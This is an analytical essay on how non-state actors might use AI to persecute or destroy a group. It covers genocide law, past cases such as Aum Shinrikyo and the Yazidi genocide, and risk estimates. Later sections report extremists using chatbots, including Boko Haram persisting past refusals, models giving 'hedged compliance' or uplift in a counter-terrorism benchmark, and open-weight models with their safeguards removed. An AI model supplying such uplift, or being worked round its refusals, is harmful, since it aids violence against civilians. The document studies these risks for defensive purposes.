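# Non-state actors who might use AI against a part of humanity, and how a joint response could be organised

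## What does it mean for an independent actor to target part of humanity with AI?

An independent actor, or non-state actor, is a person or organisation that acts without the authority of a government. In *Democratizing Harm*, a policy paper for the Brookings Institution, Kreps (2021) counts corporations, media organisations and relief charities as non-state actors, but focuses on those who might do harm, from a single hacker to militias and insurgencies.

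An independent actor targets part of humanity with artificial intelligence (AI) when it uses AI to destroy a group of people or push them out of society. Three conditions must be met. The actor must be outside government. It must single out its victims, the target group, by ethnicity, religion, nationality, sex, belief or some other trait. And AI must give the actor power it would otherwise lack. A man who plans an attack on a mosque and uses a chatbot only to correct his spelling meets the first two conditions but not the third.

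Kreps explains the third condition by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons require money, materials and scientific staff that only a wealthy state can bring together, and the states that own them have strong reasons to keep them from others. AI costs far less, private firms and universities develop most of it, and some of it is free to copy. It helps people without a state's resources do more of what they are already trying to do. Kreps was writing about drones, automated hacking and synthetic text as they stood in 2021, so her paper is more useful for understanding why private actors would want AI than what today's systems can do for them.

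### Dangers that look similar

A government that uses AI to track and detain a minority may do the same things to its victims as a private persecutor would. The difference is that police, courts and armed forces can, at least in principle, act to stop a private group, whereas a persecuting state has them on its side.

It is not always clear whether an actor is independent of a state. UN News' *Former Rwandan businessman sentenced to 30 years by UN genocide tribunal* (2010) reports that judges found Gaspard Kanyarukiga responsible for planning the killing of Tutsis who had taken refuge in a church in 1994. He was a businessman, but according to the indictment he brought police as well as militiamen to the church. The Islamic State, a jihadist movement, is also hard to classify because it ruled parts of Iraq and Syria without the backing of any recognised government.

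A person who wants to kill everyone has no target group, and this changes what the attacker needs. Someone bent on universal destruction has no use for telling people apart. Someone who hates one people has to find its members and reach them without hitting his own side, or else not mind hitting it. Software that sorts people by face, name or record is useful for the second purpose and pointless for the first. Kreps mentions minority groups within a country as possible targets of automated strikes. (An indiscriminate weapon could of course erase the distinction in practice, whatever its user had in mind.)

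An AI system might also act against the wishes of the people operating it. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin calls this an accident and reserves "misuse" for catastrophes that follow from human decisions about how to use AI. An independent actor's attack on a target group is misuse in that sense. But Martin's survey concerns outcomes at least as bad as human extinction, so the destruction of one people would not by itself fall within its scope.

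### The AI involved

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same system can do very different tasks, such as explaining a tenancy agreement in Polish and finding a mistake in a spreadsheet. An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser, that let it carry out tasks with many steps. If a teacher asked an agent to arrange a museum trip, it could look up trains, compare ticket prices and fill in the booking forms while she taught. These abilities are dual use, meaning that they can serve harmless or harmful ends. Someone who lacks accomplices can use an agent as a source of labour.

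Most people use frontier models through the developer's service, so the developer can see what they do and close their accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model responds) and run it on their own machines. A rural clinic might do this to summarise its notes without any patient's details leaving the building. The developer cannot monitor or recall a downloaded copy.

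A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits harmful use of a model, such as refusals, monitoring or account bans. An AI homework tutor that offers hints but refuses to write the essay has a very mild safeguard.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the means they already have. Suppose a novice baker gets six good loaves out of ten with a cookbook and a search engine, and seven with an AI assistant. The uplift is one loaf in ten. A professional baker might gain nothing, so an uplift figure means little unless we know whose it is and what other means they had. Trials and tests are needed to find out whether AI gives real uplift towards mass killing.

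### From exclusion to eradication

Marginalisation, one of the least severe harms, means shutting a group out of rights, services, work or public life without killing its members. A letting agency does this on a small scale if its screening software turns away applicants with certain surnames. Where the law forbids such conduct, it mostly does so through national discrimination law, and international criminal law does not cover it.

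Persecution is graver and has an international definition. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (2021), defines it as the intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights because of a group's identity. To be a crime before the court, the deprivation must also be connected with another listed crime, such as murder or imprisonment, and form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. That attack must follow a policy of a state or an organisation.

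Eradication, the most extreme form, is the attempt to make the group cease to exist. It can begin without weapons. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, "extermination" includes depriving people of food and medicine in order to destroy part of a population. Exclusion can therefore become mass killing without any change of method, if the actor withholds something people need to survive and intends them to die. An observer who saw only the early refusals would have trouble telling whether exclusion or eradication was under way.

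### What counts as genocide

Genocide is the best-known legal term for eradication, but it covers less than most people suppose. The Polish lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word in 1944, and the 1948 Genocide Convention made genocide a crime in its own right. According to the United Nations' *Definitions of Genocide and Related Crimes*, 153 states had ratified the Convention by April 2022, and customary law binds the others to the same prohibition. The prohibition applies in both peace and war.

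The crime has a physical and a mental element. The physical element is any one of five acts:

- killing members of the group;
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm;
- deliberately imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically;
- imposing measures meant to prevent births within it;
- forcibly transferring its children to another group.

Only the first of these is killing in the plain sense.

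The mental element of genocide is an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such, in whole or in part. According to the United Nations, this is the hardest element to establish. An intent to disperse a group or wipe out its culture is not enough. The part under attack must be "substantial", though it can lie within a limited area. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY, accepted in 1999 that an attack on a group's leaders might qualify even if few people were killed, because of how their loss would affect the rest of the group.

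That judgment also shows how demanding the proof of intent can be. Goran Jelisić had killed detainees at a camp in the Bosnian town of Brčko. He called himself the "Serbian Adolf", and witnesses recalled him saying he wanted to kill all Muslims. The ICTY trial judges still acquitted him of genocide. He had picked victims at random and let some prisoners go with passes, and the judges took this as a sign that he was a disturbed man killing arbitrarily rather than someone with a settled resolve to destroy a group. They convicted him of murder and other crimes and sentenced him to 40 years. Appeal judges later faulted the acquittal but ordered no new trial. A company reading a stranger's messages to a chatbot has much less evidence of intent than these courts had, and they disagreed even about a man who announced his purpose and killed in front of witnesses.

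The Convention protects only the groups it lists. The UN's Mapping Report on the Democratic Republic of the Congo describes national groups as people with a distinct nationality or national origin, and ethnic groups as people who share a language and traditions or a cultural heritage. The list leaves out political groups, women, men, gay people, disabled people, and any class or profession. The crime of persecution fills part of this gap, because it covers political, cultural and gender groups, and groups targeted on any other ground that international law universally recognises as impermissible. But persecution requires the policy of a state or organisation. A man who set out on his own to kill as many women as possible would therefore commit neither genocide nor persecution, and states would have to prosecute him under national laws on murder and terrorism.

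### Private persons as perpetrators

Article IV of the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2023), an anniversary edition of the treaty, provides for the punishment of "private individuals" as well as rulers and public officials. Article III also makes conspiracy, public incitement, attempt and complicity punishable, so a prosecutor can bring charges before a massacre takes place.

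Whether one person can commit the crime alone is less settled. The ICTY judges thought it "theoretically possible", because the 1948 definition does not require an organisation or a plan, but they expected it to be very difficult to prove without one. For cases before the International Criminal Court, the court's *Elements of Crimes* (2000) also requires that the conduct either formed part of a "manifest pattern of similar conduct" against the group or could by itself have destroyed the group or part of it. If there is a pattern, one victim is enough. An attacker with no movement around him must meet the second alternative, which takes enormous destructive power. Case Matrix Network, a commentary service on international criminal law, cites the scholar Lee's suggestion that this wording might fit a single use of a weapon of mass destruction.

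Judges have since argued over how real the danger to the group must be. In 2009 a majority at the International Criminal Court, deciding on an arrest warrant for Sudan's president Omar al-Bashir, held that genocide is complete only when the conduct poses a concrete threat to the group's existence. According to Case Matrix Network, Judge Ušacka objected in her dissent that this would make the second alternative redundant, since every pattern of attacks would already have to be dangerous enough to destroy the group. On the majority's reading, whether a lone attacker is guilty of the completed crime depends on his capability as well as his hatred, and AI might change that capability.

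### Four kinds of independent actor

Independent actors differ most in what they have to work with. The table gives typical positions, and there are exceptions to every cell.

| Actor | People | Money | Secrecy | Access to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | One | Wages or savings | High, as no accomplice can talk | Public services and open-weight models |
| Small cell | A handful, with some division of skills | Pooled but modest | Falls with each recruit | Much the same as the individual's |
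| Armed movement | Hundreds or thousands | Donations, crime, local taxes | Low, though single plots may stay hidden | Public tools, often through intermediaries |
| Company, or an insider within one | Skilled staff; an insider may have only himself | Large; an insider controls little of it | Commercial confidentiality, but colleagues may notice | Direct control of a system and perhaps of its safeguards |

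A person acting alone is short of labour and expertise. AI agents could supply some of both without adding another person who might back out and go to the police. The crime of conspiracy also requires at least two people, so someone who replaced accomplices with software would presumably not be guilty of it.

Each time a small cell recruits someone, it gains a skill but becomes easier to discover. If AI can do the missing specialist's work, the cell can stay small. Some hacking groups already come together loosely around a shared interest, without the structure of a terrorist organisation.

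Armed movements already have people, so they need AI least for manpower. Their wider pattern of conduct can also make one household's crimes count as genocide. The American Society of International Law reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the genocide conviction of Taha A.-J., an Islamic State member, for crimes against Yazidis, a religious minority in Iraq. The judges reasoned that the organised enslavement of Yazidi women and girls served to destroy the minority. In July 2026, a Munich court convicted an Iraqi couple of genocide in a case about two enslaved Yazidi girls (*Irakisches Ehepaar wegen Völkermordes verurteilt*, 2026). According to the prosecution, the couple bought the girls at a bazaar, forbade them to practise their religion and later passed them on to other members of the movement (Deutschlandfunk, *Lebenslange Haft wegen Versklavung jesidischer Mädchen*,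 2026).

Unlike the other actors, the company may already have the AI system they are trying to reach. It also has lawyers, customers and a reputation to lose, so open violence is unlikely and quiet exclusion is more plausible. As an illustration, Martin describes a fictional firm that uses its lead in AI to dominate its market, manipulate public opinion and escape regulation, with little regard for human rights in poorer countries. According to the survey itself, Martin's ratings of how likely such scenarios are rest on intuition.

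An insider, such as an engineer or executive, may turn the company's system to a purpose that the company does not share. Such a person combines something like a lone attacker's secrecy with access that no outsider has. A firm can also have no quarrel with the target group but sell its services to someone who does. The tribunal for Rwanda held in its Akayesu judgment, which the ICTY judges cited in Jelisić's case, that a person who knowingly contributes to a group's destruction without sharing the aim is guilty of complicity in genocide, not of genocide itself.

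## Who has tried to destroy a people or humanity, and how many such actors are there?

Money, staff and access to AI make an actor dangerous only if it wants to do harm. In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) called this the coupling of agent and tool, where a tool is any technology someone could use to achieve a goal and an agent is whoever chooses to use it. Torres complained that researchers had studied the tools closely but lumped the agents together as "terrorists" or "psychopaths".

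Torres asks us to imagine two worlds. The first is full of weapons that could wipe out the species, but its inhabitants are peaceable and almost never turn to violence. The second has a single such weapon and a warlike population. Someone who only counted weapons would think the second world safer, though a deliberate catastrophe is much more likely there. (Accidents are another matter, and Torres thinks they would be the main danger in the peaceable world.)

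Torres (2016) argues in *Who would destroy the world?* that anyone who would press a button that killed everyone must want all other people dead and place no value on surviving. That rules out most terrorists. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have achieved its aim of winning Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. Torres worries more about apocalyptic believers, environmental extremists, superintelligent machines, and people with private grievances, such as school shooters. Torres also lists rogue states, which are unlikely to seek human extinction but might impose a lasting tyranny.

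Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, later sorted dangerous agents by what they want to bring about, whatever their reasons. There are four goals:

- killing a large portion of the human population;
- destroying civilisation;
- triggering global violence or an apocalyptic war;
- causing human extinction.

People with similar motives can have different goals. The Gaia Liberation Front, a radical environmental group, called for the end of humankind, while Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, wanted to bring down industrial society but not wipe out humanity.

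### Where hatred of one group fits

Torres's list does not include the destruction of one people. The closest item is killing a large portion of humanity, but a people of half a million is less than 0.01% of the world's population. Some actors who target a particular group fit better under apocalyptic war. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) describes James Ellison, who led an American militia called The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord. Ellison believed that Christ would return only after a race war between white Europeans and everybody else. FJehn can easily imagine the militia pressing the button that would kill everyone. That seems doubtful if Ellison hoped his own side would win.

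An actor who wants to destroy one group and preserve another would therefore fail Torres's button test and still be extremely dangerous. He need not be suicidal, and his political programme may depend on his own people flourishing. Many movements that the test excludes become relevant once suicide is no longer a requirement.

Torres's treatment of the Islamic State shows how hard it can be to classify such a movement. *Agential Risks* puts it among groups that have advocated something like killing everyone, because its followers expected a final battle and the damnation of those who reject Islam. Four months later, Torres wrote in *Who would destroy the world?* that weapons of total destruction would interfere with the movement's plan for Muslim control of the Middle East. The second reading better fits what the movement did to the Yazidis.

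### Why attempts on humanity are rare

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) accept that among eight billion people, at least a handful almost certainly want to exterminate the rest. They are reassured that one person can do little to achieve this. An attack on that scale would be much easier for several people working together, but nearly all of them would have to share that aim. Family loyalty, romance or a taste for excitement may draw someone into an ordinary terrorist group, but would seldom persuade anyone to accept the end of the world. That takes a shared ideology, and few ideologies could justify such an attack.

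Kallenborn and Ackerman find three plausible motives for destroying humanity. Some believers think a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can begin. Some environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet. Strong negative utilitarianism, a moral theory that aims only to reduce suffering, could imply that ending all human life would be a kindness. Kallenborn and Ackerman have not seen any violent group adopt this theory as its platform.

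A motivated group would still need the capability to destroy humanity. A direct attack would take scientific expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, even one backed by a state. Sabotage might take much less. For example, a sympathiser inside a space agency could wreck a mission to deflect an asteroid, but this would matter only if a large asteroid were heading for Earth. An ordinary attack could also do wider damage by accident, perhaps by provoking a government into a reckless response. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* also stresses that each route depends on rare circumstances coming together. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that success is extremely unlikely in the near to medium term, although they name AI among the advances that could lower the barriers considerably.

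Their argument is less comforting when the victims are one people. Killing half a million takes less power than killing eight billion, though an attacker who wants to spare his own side must also control who is killed. The point about motivation hardly applies, because many people share a hatred of some other group, and a recruit can act on it without accepting his own death or his family's.

### Aum Shinrikyo

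Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement whose leader, Shoko Asahara, combined Buddhist, Hindu and Christian beliefs. He expected Armageddon to come as a third world war. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, he came to believe that Aum had to bring about the apocalypse and that he would emerge as a new Christ. The movement first ran for seats in the Japanese parliament. After losing the election, it turned to violence and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device for causing earthquakes.

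Few terrorist groups have had as many resources as Aum Shinrikyo. Followers handed over their savings and property, the movement ran businesses, and it recruited graduates in chemistry, physics and medicine. It spent several years developing weapons, but its biological programme failed. On 20 March 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The attack did not lead to war. Police raided Aum's premises within days and arrested its leader, Shoko Asahara, that May.

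The group had money and scientists and wanted to start a world war, but its attack killed 13 people. This is good evidence that money and scientists are not enough to carry out such a plan, though it is only one case. Kallenborn and Ackerman also warn that failed plots may be a poor guide to a successful one, which might have whatever the failed ones lacked.

Researchers also disagree about what Aum wanted. Torres treats it as a group that tried to set off the apocalypse, as do Kallenborn and Ackerman. FJehn reports that the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the attack, some of them in prison, and concluded that they expected outside powers to cause a nuclear war and hoped to survive it, rebuild the world and hold power in Japan. Both accounts could be true if the leader's plans went further than his followers' hopes. In either case, Aum meant some people to survive.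 A group called RISE had a more extreme version of this aim and sought to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small set of enlightened revolutionaries.

### Islamic State and the Yazidis

The Islamic State had less scientific ambition than Aum but did far more harm to the group it targeted. In June 2014 it captured Mosul, in northern Iraq. On 3 August its fighters attacked the nearby district of Sinjar, home to most of Iraq's Yazidis, whom it regarded as pagans it was entitled to enslave. The Kurdish troops guarding the district withdrew, and the villagers had little to defend themselves with. Tens of thousands fled up Mount Sinjar in the heat, and some died there of thirst.

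Fighters separated the captured men from the women. They killed men and older boys who refused to convert, sold women and girls into slavery, and sent younger boys to camps to be trained as soldiers. Thousands died and thousands more became captives. American air strikes and Kurdish fighters from Syria helped most of the people on the mountain escape.

In June 2016 the UN's commission of inquiry on Syria concluded that the Islamic State had committed genocide against the Yazidis and was still committing it. The commission found acts of all five kinds listed in the Genocide Convention, including killings, sexual slavery, deadly living conditions, the separation of men and women to prevent Yazidi births, and the removal of children from their families. The German convictions of members who enslaved Yazidis concern individual households within this larger crime.

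The attackers had guns and vehicles but needed no advanced technology, and their targets lived in known villages. They also had thousands of men willing to shoot people and to guard, buy and sell captives, and enough territory to hold the captives for years. A small group without an army would need a substitute for those men, perhaps AI agents, to attempt anything similar.

### Personality, ideology and obedience

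Did these crimes happen because of what their leaders were like? Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, think personality plays a substantial part in atrocities, at least under autocratic rule. They call a person malevolent who shows a high degree of at least some of the "Dark Tetrad" traits:

- **Narcissism** is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with a craving for admiration.
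- **Psychopathy** combines callousness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy and guilt.
- **Machiavellianism** means manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with no concern for morality.
- **Sadism** is taking pleasure in other people's pain.

The traits tend to go together, and most people have them to a small degree. Someone who enjoys a rival politician's embarrassing slip, for example, shows a very mild form of sadism.

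Part of the evidence is biographical. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture. After the 1944 plot against him, Hitler had the plotters' executions filmed and reportedly watched the film repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann admit that judging the personalities of dead people is uncertain. Historians may also notice cruelty more readily in leaders who went on to kill millions.

Althaus and Baumann also cite surveys of living people. In some, sadistic and psychopathic traits predicted support for political violence. In others, Machiavellianism and psychopathy predicted racist attitudes, including support for neo-Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan. Psychopathy also predicts homicide. But supporting violence is very different from organising it, and the researchers did not observe anyone attempting mass killing in any of these studies.

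The main objection is that ideology and obedience explain more than personality does. Fascism, violent communism and religious fanaticism have moved far more people than any personality disorder could. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, many ordinary volunteers obeyed an instruction to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks. Althaus and Baumann concede much of this, and say that dangerous ideologies have plausibly affected history much more than individual personality has. But they reply that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did much less harm, and that malevolent people are drawn to violent creeds and make them worse. They also concentrate on personality because tens of millions of people already work against extremism and political instability. That may be a sensible reason to choose a research topic, but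 it isn't evidence about what causes atrocities.

For the Yazidi genocide, the objection seems right about the rank and file. The people who bought, guarded or resold captives were probably not all sadists. More likely, they accepted a doctrine and did what those around them were doing. Personality may still help to explain who starts such a movement and how far it goes. It probably matters more for a lone attacker, who has nobody to obey. A leader who could give his orders to software would also depend less on the obedience of others, and victims would lose the protection that reluctant subordinates sometimes provide.

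Malevolence is a poor basis for counting dangerous people because the traits vary by degree, so any total depends on where the researcher draws the line. The most malevolent one per cent of the world's population would be about 80 million people, nearly all of whom will never kill anyone. Psychologists also tend to study people in prison or therapy, whereas Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people have enough self-control to avoid both. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors*, a short profile by a careers charity, says it is unclear how large the problem is compared with others and identifies very little work on it.

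### Estimating the number of dangerous actors

A rough estimate multiplies three factors:

number of dangerous actors = people with access × share with intent × share able to act

Suppose ten million people have access to a powerful tool, one in a million of them intends mass killing, and one in ten of those could carry it out. That gives one dangerous person. If the true share with intent is one in 100,000, there are ten. If access is also ten times wider than assumed, there are 100. A tenfold error in any factor makes the result wrong by a factor of ten, and errors in the same direction multiply.

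Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives figures for one threat, an epidemic started deliberately by an individual or very small group. The estimate begins with roughly 220 million people who have the means to try. About 20 million of them have a science or engineering degree, and 150,000 have a doctorate in laboratory biology. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 of the 220 million, or one in 2,500, could do the technical work and overcome the practical obstacles around it.

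Righetti assumes that very few scientists would attempt a biological attack: in a given year, 0.3 per million biologists with doctorates and 0.03 per million other science graduates. Righetti also assumes that one attack in five would grow into an epidemic. The resulting chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. Dividing 0.15% by one fifth gives a 0.75% chance of a capable attempt each year, or about one every 130 years. There would be one every 13 years if ten times as many people were willing, or every 1,300 years if a tenth as many were.

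Righetti also estimates that, without further precautions, a future AI system that helps with both laboratory work and planning would raise the yearly chance to about 1%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. Six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, reviewed the work and gave median estimates of 0.1% without such a system and 0.6% with it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they filled in the parameters of the same model and had little more data than Righetti.

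In the AI scenario, Righetti doubles the rate at which science graduates would try and also raises their chance of success. This seems reasonable, since people are more likely to attempt what they think they can do. The three factors are therefore not independent. A tool that raises ability may also raise intent, so an estimate that changes only one could be too low.

The best data are on access, because governments and universities count graduates and companies can count their customers. Even so, Righetti's estimate of the number of laboratory biologists with doctorates ranges from 40,000 to 400,000.

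Records of past attempts give some evidence of ability. One database that Righetti uses lists 581 attempts by violent non-state actors to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Among individuals seeking biological agents, 10 of 48 succeeded. These rates are probably too high, because failed attempts are harder to discover. Obtaining a dangerous substance is also different from killing many people with it. As of 2025, Righetti knew of no public experiment on how well non-experts perform the laboratory work. The experts' guesses differed by several orders of magnitude.

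Researchers know less about intent than about any other factor. There have been very few serious attempts, and people have good reason to hide such plans. Knutsson pointed out that one list of people who had voiced a wish to kill everyone would miss anyone who had kept quiet. FJehn, on the other hand, cites the scholar Justin Meggitt, who warns that apocalyptic language leads analysts to see danger where there is none, and notes that groups may use such language to attract recruits or keep members in hard times.

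Righetti's figures for intent also cannot simply be applied to an actor with a target group, because they concern epidemics, which spread regardless of whom the attacker hates. More people probably want to destroy a particular group than want to start a pandemic, which would raise the estimate. But they need a weapon or method that spares their own side, which would lower it. There is too little evidence to say which effect is larger.

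A single average for ability also leaves out large differences in power. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the many weak actors or the few strong ones pose the greater biological risk. They modelled an attack as a chain of steps, all of which must succeed. If a strong actor has a 90% chance at each step and a weak one 50%, the strong actor completes a ten-step attack about 35% of the time and the weak one about once in a thousand tries. Even if there are 100 weak actors for every strong one, those 100 would together average about 0.1 successes. With three steps, the strong actor's chance rises to 73%, but the 100 weak actors would average more than 12 successes.

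The numbers in this illustration are invented, but *Who Should We Fear More* reaches the same general result. The likely perpetrator is a powerful actor when the chain of steps is long, and weaker actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls. Because the chain is currently long, FJehn worries more about large institutions than about isolated fanatics. That would include AI companies and the people who run them. If AI removes steps, or makes each one easier for people with few resources, lone individuals and small cells become a larger part of the problem.

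## What have violent groups and individuals done with AI so far?

The best-documented use is propaganda. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly survey, describes extremists who generate memes and faked video and run chatbots to attract recruits. Much of this material is hateful but legal, because most AI tools refuse to produce illegal content. Europol also found extremists using AI for preliminary research on attacks. This research matters more for mass killing than propaganda does, because it could remove some of the obstacles that have kept weak actors from doing much damage.

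### Attacks and plots

Some extremists have gone further and used AI to plan or research violence. Small Wars Journal (2025) reported a notable rise in such cases in 2025.

A rise like this can happen without AI making anyone more dangerous. Suppose 100 people plan attacks each year, in the same way they always have. If the share who use chatbots for everyday tasks rises from 5% to 30%, the number of "AI-assisted" plots rises from five to 30. Chatbot use has grown quickly among people in general, and there is no reason to expect would-be attackers to be an exception.

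Tech Against Terrorism, a group that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, keeps a tracker of incidents. It contains more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant", according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention congress. The group links these cases to more than 70 deaths and at least 11 AI tools. The tracker also covers violent extremism and mass violence, so its total includes more than terrorist attacks.

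The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) describes a case cited by Tech Against Terrorism, the car bombing near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. The bombing killed at least a dozen people, which would be about a sixth of the deaths that Tech Against Terrorism links to AI. The plotters belonged to a cell aligned with al-Qaeda, and their "in-house engineer" had used both ChatGPT and YouTube for research. It is unclear how much of the death toll should be attributed to ChatGPT, because the cell also had a technical specialist, accomplices and YouTube, and might well have built the bomb without a chatbot.

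A count of this kind cannot show whether the attacks would have happened without AI. If a list records any use of AI in planning, an attacker who asked a chatbot for a bus timetable would count the same as one who used it to solve a problem that had defeated him for months. The death toll also does not show how many of the attackers chose their victims by religion, ethnicity or some other trait, because it combines attacks on targets as different as police officers and synagogues.

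Some cases have probably gone uncounted. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) examined a cluster of violent incidents from 2025 and 2026 and found that the usual counterterrorism methods, such as monitoring social media and running informants, would have missed the AI involvement in nearly all of them. Ordinary internet use is easier to notice. Europol reports that two young Belgians who tried to make explosives in September 2025 were discovered because of their web searches. The true number of AI-assisted plots could therefore be well above 30, even if AI made a real difference in far fewer than 30.

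### AI inside an armed movement

Boko Haram is a jihadist insurgency in northeast Nigeria with two rival factions, one of them aligned with the Islamic State. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, interviewed former members about their use of AI and published the results in July 2026 as *God has helped us, and so will AI*. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people from both factions. Juelich writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that she did the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026, and that the factions had been using AI in their everyday work since 2023.

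The former members said the factions had used most of the major chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to identify captured military equipment, repair weapons, make explosives more powerful and keep their operations secret. Commanders asked for tactical advice before and during attacks, and afterwards went over what had gone wrong. One fighter recalled an attack by 200 men in which 60 died. He said AI helped the group learn that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. Other requests, such as how to jump a motorcycle over a trench, would have looked harmless on their own.

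Foreign jihadists, some connected with the Islamic State, came to the camps to train selected commanders. One session reportedly brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Both factions set up specialist units that held the accounts and paid for subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally had no access, so they passed their questions up to the unit. The chatbots sometimes refused to answer, but the former members considered this a manageable nuisance.

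These accounts suggest that AI can help organised groups as well as lone attackers. An armed movement has little need of AI for manpower, but it may have very few engineers or staff officers, and Boko Haram seems to have used chatbots in place of both. In July 2025, Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism law for the British government, expected any gains to matter more to lone attackers than to organised groups. Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’* reports that he thought the threat would remain theoretical until there was evidence of use in practice. If Juelich's interviewees are right, such use had begun about two years earlier.

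*Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) likewise described terrorists' adoption of AI as relatively slow, which was a fair reading of what was public at the time. But Juelich told AFP that adoption had been much faster and more systematic than researchers thought (eNCA, *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*). Groups publicise their propaganda, but they have good reason to hide a unit that advises commanders in a forest camp, and it took interviews with defectors to find this one.

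The interviews are more credible because members of two mutually hostile factions gave similar accounts, and because Juelich spoke to many of them more than once, which makes it harder to keep up an invented story. But people who have left an armed group may exaggerate what they knew, or credit a machine with ideas that came from a comrade. Since access was so restricted, some of them may have been repeating what others had told them.

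It is also hard to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed. The foreign trainers presumably had military knowledge, and losing 60 of 200 men was a strong reason to use smaller units even without a chatbot's advice. Juelich does not claim to have measured how much AI improved the factions' capabilities, or that it enabled any attack they could not otherwise have carried out. She also did not test whether the most recent safeguards would have stopped them.

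The study is good evidence that a large armed movement found AI useful enough to train people in it and pay for it over several years. It is much weaker evidence about how many more people died as a result. Some of the former members were open to using weapons that cause mass casualties, but Juelich writes that the known cases have not reached that level. The uses the former members described involved weapons, tactics and secrecy. None involved finding the members of a particular people, which an attacker with a target group may need to do.

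Juelich also describes a case outside Nigeria, in which the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, used Anthropic's coding agent instead of a human programmer to write guidance software for a rocket. Because the Houthis govern territory and have a state's support, it is doubtful that they count as an independent actor. Still, a programmer is the kind of specialist that a small cell would have to recruit if it could not use AI.

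### What chatbots provide when tested

Tests don't depend on unreliable memories, because the tester can see every question and answer. In mid-2026, Tech Against Terrorism published the largest one on terrorism, the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert* reports that the group put almost 2,400 prompts to 27 models. The prompts were based on real terrorism cases and covered propaganda, radicalisation, weapons and attack planning. Each prompt was a single request with no follow-up. Graders then judged whether the answer gave a would-be attacker more than an ordinary web search would have.

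The models refused outright in 57% of cases, gave what the graders considered meaningful uplift in about a third, and did neither in the remaining tenth or so. In 15% of cases the model opened with a warning or refusal and then supplied the content anyway, which the group calls "hedged compliance". A company that counted every answer beginning with "I can't help with that" as a refusal would therefore overestimate its safeguards.

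Claude fully refused 89% of the requests and scored 98 out of 100 on the group's safety index, which accounts for how serious the help was. Gemini scored 90, ChatGPT 86 and Grok 83. The comparison is not fair, however, because the group tested a paid, more advanced version of Claude against the lightest consumer versions of the others.

Two open-weight models whose safeguards had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of dangerous requests. They do not account for the overall result. Even if every answer from these two counted as uplift, the other 25 would still have given uplift about 28% of the time, assuming each model received the same number of prompts. The two models also show that better refusals in future products can do little about copies that people have already downloaded.

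Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, called the single-prompt test a "best case scenario" because a determined attacker would keep asking. Boko Haram's trained users did keep trying after refusals, so he is probably right that the test understates how much text such people can extract. But the test could also overstate uplift, because the graders judged written answers and nobody tried to carry them out. A plausible answer may contain mistakes that a beginner cannot spot, or require skills that a beginner does not have.

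Tech Against Terrorism paid for the work itself, so no AI company influenced the result through funding. But it has some interest in the subject because it is offering the benchmark to the industry as a service. That is no reason to dismiss the figures, but an independent replication with the same settings for every model would be useful.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. This agrees with the benchmark about refusals, and the GAO has no product to sell. Viable plans alone do not show uplift, since the investigators could perhaps have written one themselves with a few days in a library. To judge uplift, we would need to know how the plans compared with what an untrained person produces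 from a web search, and what would have happened when such a person tried to follow them.

### Is AI making terrorism different or only more efficient?

The evidence so far fits two readings. AI may be helping violent people do familiar things faster and more cheaply, without much changing the kind of attack they can carry out. Or it may be starting to give small groups abilities that only large or expert ones used to have.

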